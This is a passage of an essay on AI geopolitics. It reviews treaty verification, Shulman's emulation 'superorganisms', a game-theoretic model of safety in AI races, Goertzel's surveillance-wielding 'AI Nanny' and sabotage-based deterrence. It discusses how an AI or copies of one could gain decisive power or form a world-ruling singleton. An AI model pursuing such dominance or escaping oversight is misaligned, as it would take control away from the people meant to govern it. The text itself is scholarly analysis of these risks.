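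Inspectors are more likely to find a secret project if it takes longer. If they have a 10% chance each month of finding a project, they have a 72% chance of catching one that takes a year, but only a 27% chance if it takes three months. Huge data centres are hard to hide, but a government may not want foreign inspectors to look inside them.

A War on the Rocks article on verifying an AI agreement asks who would have to reveal what, which other secrets inspections would expose, and whether inspectors would find a breach in time. It adds that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose such agreements altogether. They observe that the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. Shulman and Armstrong started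 from much the same observation but thought it would make a treaty especially valuable.

### Copies that inspect one another

Emulations might solve the commitment problem in a way humans cannot. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) responded directly to Bostrom's 2004 argument. He called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. An emulation might accept deletion because it regards an identical copy as itself, or because it cares more about a cause than about surviving, as some soldiers do.

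Superorganisms would be very productive. They could save an emulation at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task, and then delete it. They could also try different training on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. Shulman expected superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market, because at subsistence wages even a modest advantage would let them outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned them might fall behind countries that allowed them.

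He also thought they could make war more likely, because deterrence that works on humans might fail against them. Suppose that two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and that whoever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Attackers who care about their own survival as individuals each face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, the loss could be like the routine deletion and replacement of copies. If its population doubled every three weeks and it could build or capture enough hardware, it would recover in about ten weeks.

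But the same shared aims could make agreements easier to enforce. In Shulman's example, two states that distrust each other are each governed by copies from a different superorganism. They form inspection teams with members from both. The teams run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code everyone can read. All the members see the same sensory data, and each can independently warn the outside world of a violation.

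An inspector could normally spy for its own side, so states restrict access to their most sensitive sites. The team's messages would be public and too short to hide a code, to prevent such spying. The states would also regularly restore the inspectors from an earlier saved copy, so that they forgot what they had seen. Each state could then admit inspectors everywhere without helping a future attacker. Shulman thought that more and more superorganisms could join such an arrangement until it became a singleton.

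This is perhaps the most detailed proposal from the period for reaching a singleton by agreement. It addresses Fearon's problem because members do not have to trust each other's promises, as long as inspectors can reach every important site and members can punish a violator in time. A state with a secret computing centre could still cheat. The method also works only once emulations govern rival states, so it would not help during the race to create them, and competition might already have changed their values by the time they governed.

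Shulman recognised that copies of one loyal emulation could staff an entire army and police force, with one officer for every other resident if necessary, and could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. He concluded that superorganisms increase the danger of a singleton with bad values but reduce the danger of uncontrolled competition. He suggested choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, so that any singleton they formed would keep more of what humans value. Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, described the paper as an auxiliary argument for a view he attributed to Yudkowsky's institute, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

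### How competition affects safety

A race to build AI could end in disaster even if nobody attacked anyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

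A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. People who expect the winner to share the benefits would have low enmity, while those who expect a permanent tyranny would have high enmity.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the reduction makes disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If this is 1 or more,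 the teams take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas when μ is 1, which means that a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are known |
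|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and if capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make it less likely that a weak one will win. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

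Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when skipping precautions would help them win. A team that knows it is weak may gamble, and a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind may drop precautions to stay ahead. Ignorance is safest in every case Armstrong and colleagues examined. If μ is 2 and two teams have the maximum enmity, the risk is zero when neither knows anything, 33% when each knows its own capability and 42% when both know everything.

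Treaty inspectors would reveal how capable each side is. If the treaty then failed, the teams would race with better information and might take more risks than before. But Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. If an agreement held, it could move the teams away from the equilibrium altogether, and the extra knowledge would then do less harm.

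They mainly recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and encouraging teams to merge. A single team would have no one to race, so it could take every precaution. But a merger of all the world's leading projects would need many of the powers of a singleton to stop new competitors from starting. The model assumes that teams can judge how dangerous their own shortcuts are, and it leaves out sabotage and war. Its percentages show how the factors interact and are not forecasts.

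### A guardian for 200 years

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis forecast a war later this century over whether to build godlike machines, and he thought it might kill billions of people. One side, the Terrans, would put humanity's survival above everything else, while the other, the Cosmists, would want to build the machines even if they replaced us.

A third group, the Cyborgists, hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) reports that de Garis thought this largely a delusion, because a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than all human brains today, so the human part of any combined mind would soon be irrelevant. De Garis's forecast makes a peaceful singleton look difficult for a reason that Fearon's model leaves out. Belief would divide the two sides, and both might have supporters in every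 country. An agency could provoke the Cosmists by banning superior machines or the Terrans by allowing them. But the forecast depends on how strongly de Garis expected people to feel, and many deep disagreements about technology have never led to war.

Goertzel, a friend of de Garis who also worked on AI, hoped to gain time with a temporary guardian, the AI Nanny. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies and help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

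His argument for the nanny was mainly practical. He argued that nobody could halt technology, that small groups would be able to do more and more damage, and that humans would be unable to watch everyone. He also thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably stayed friendly. He wanted the nanny to be temporary because he thought a permanent ban on new technologies would be undesirable. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), his later article, also considers a nanny that would prevent such a superintelligence forever.

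The nanny would be a singleton while it lasted, and Goertzel admitted that setting it up would require something like a world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do today, or one party would have to install it without asking anyone else. He found both conceivable and expected cooperation to become easier as leaders came to understand the dangers. But a common danger may also persuade each government that it must install the nanny itself, and installing it alone would give rivals a reason to attack.

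The 200-year limit gives these rivals some reassurance only if they believe the nanny will keep to it. They might also suspect its builders of giving themselves sole control through a secret command. Goertzel replied that the builders would have good reason not to do this, since anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. He thought an open, international and democratic project would make such a trick less likely. He answered only "Oops" to the worry that people might discover a fatal flaw after switching the nanny on.

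Two further objections concern whether anyone could build the nanny in time. A reader of Goertzel's essay expected several human-level AIs to appear at about the same time, some of them warlike, so the nanny might not be the most powerful. This is a serious problem for any restrained design, because restraints take extra work that other developers can skip. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, that a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence, in which case it would save little time. Goertzel could answer that a mind's goals are easier to keep fixed if the mind is not rapidly redesigning itself, but the nanny would still have to understand those goals correctly from the start.

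### Deterring anyone from taking control

Bostrom returned to the technological route in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let a project dominate the world. He thought a project was more likely to gain one if AI went from human-level to superhuman ability quickly, because its competitors would have less time to catch up. A project with this advantage might not use it to take over the world, just as the United States did not when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom argued that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it might be less averse to risk than human leaders and would not need the support of a large, divided organisation.

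He also wanted projects to cooperate, and proposed that superintelligence be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. If developers promised early to share the gains, others would have less to fear from their success, and enmity in the race model would fall. But the winner would have to keep the promise when it no longer needed anyone's goodwill, which is the problem Fearon described.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence. It argues that secret information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds one. Preparations for an attack could be hard to tell from preparations for defence, and a state that believed its rival was months from a decisive lead would have little time to find out which it was seeing.

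In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang saw this danger as a possible source of stability. They argued that if one state made a bid for sole control through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Since every state would know this, none would have much reason to make such a bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

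Fearon's example shows why a threat of sabotage could be credible. Suppose sabotage reduces the declining state's total payoff by 0.2 but restores an equal division for all ten periods. Sabotage is then worth 4.8 to that state, while waiting is worth at most 1. Sabotage could also do far less damage than a full war. But it has to stop every attempt at sole control. If each attempt has a 5% chance of escaping sabotage, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds.

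The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also inexact. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while a saboteur has to act before the other side has done any harm, and perhaps before anyone can tell how close the rival project is to success. Acting too early may start a war over a project that was no threat, while waiting too long may leave the saboteur unable to stop it. The other side could also hide its computers, spread them across many sites, or answer the sabotage with an attack. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, questions how well lessons from the nuclear age apply to superintelligence.

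Experts also disagree about when the danger would be greatest. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the worst risks come from the ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives or from the speed of the race. Deterrence by sabotage depends heavily on the period before human-level AI, because states would have to agree, at least roughly, on which projects were too dangerous to tolerate. Clear limits and inspections could help them agree, but would require some of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace.

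Even if the threat worked, it would stop a benevolent singleton as readily as a tyrannical one, because rivals could not easily tell them apart in advance. Several independent powers would remain, and they could keep competing in any way that did not provoke sabotage. A state that let its fitness-maximisers multiply slowly, without seeking a decisive lead, might never provoke it.
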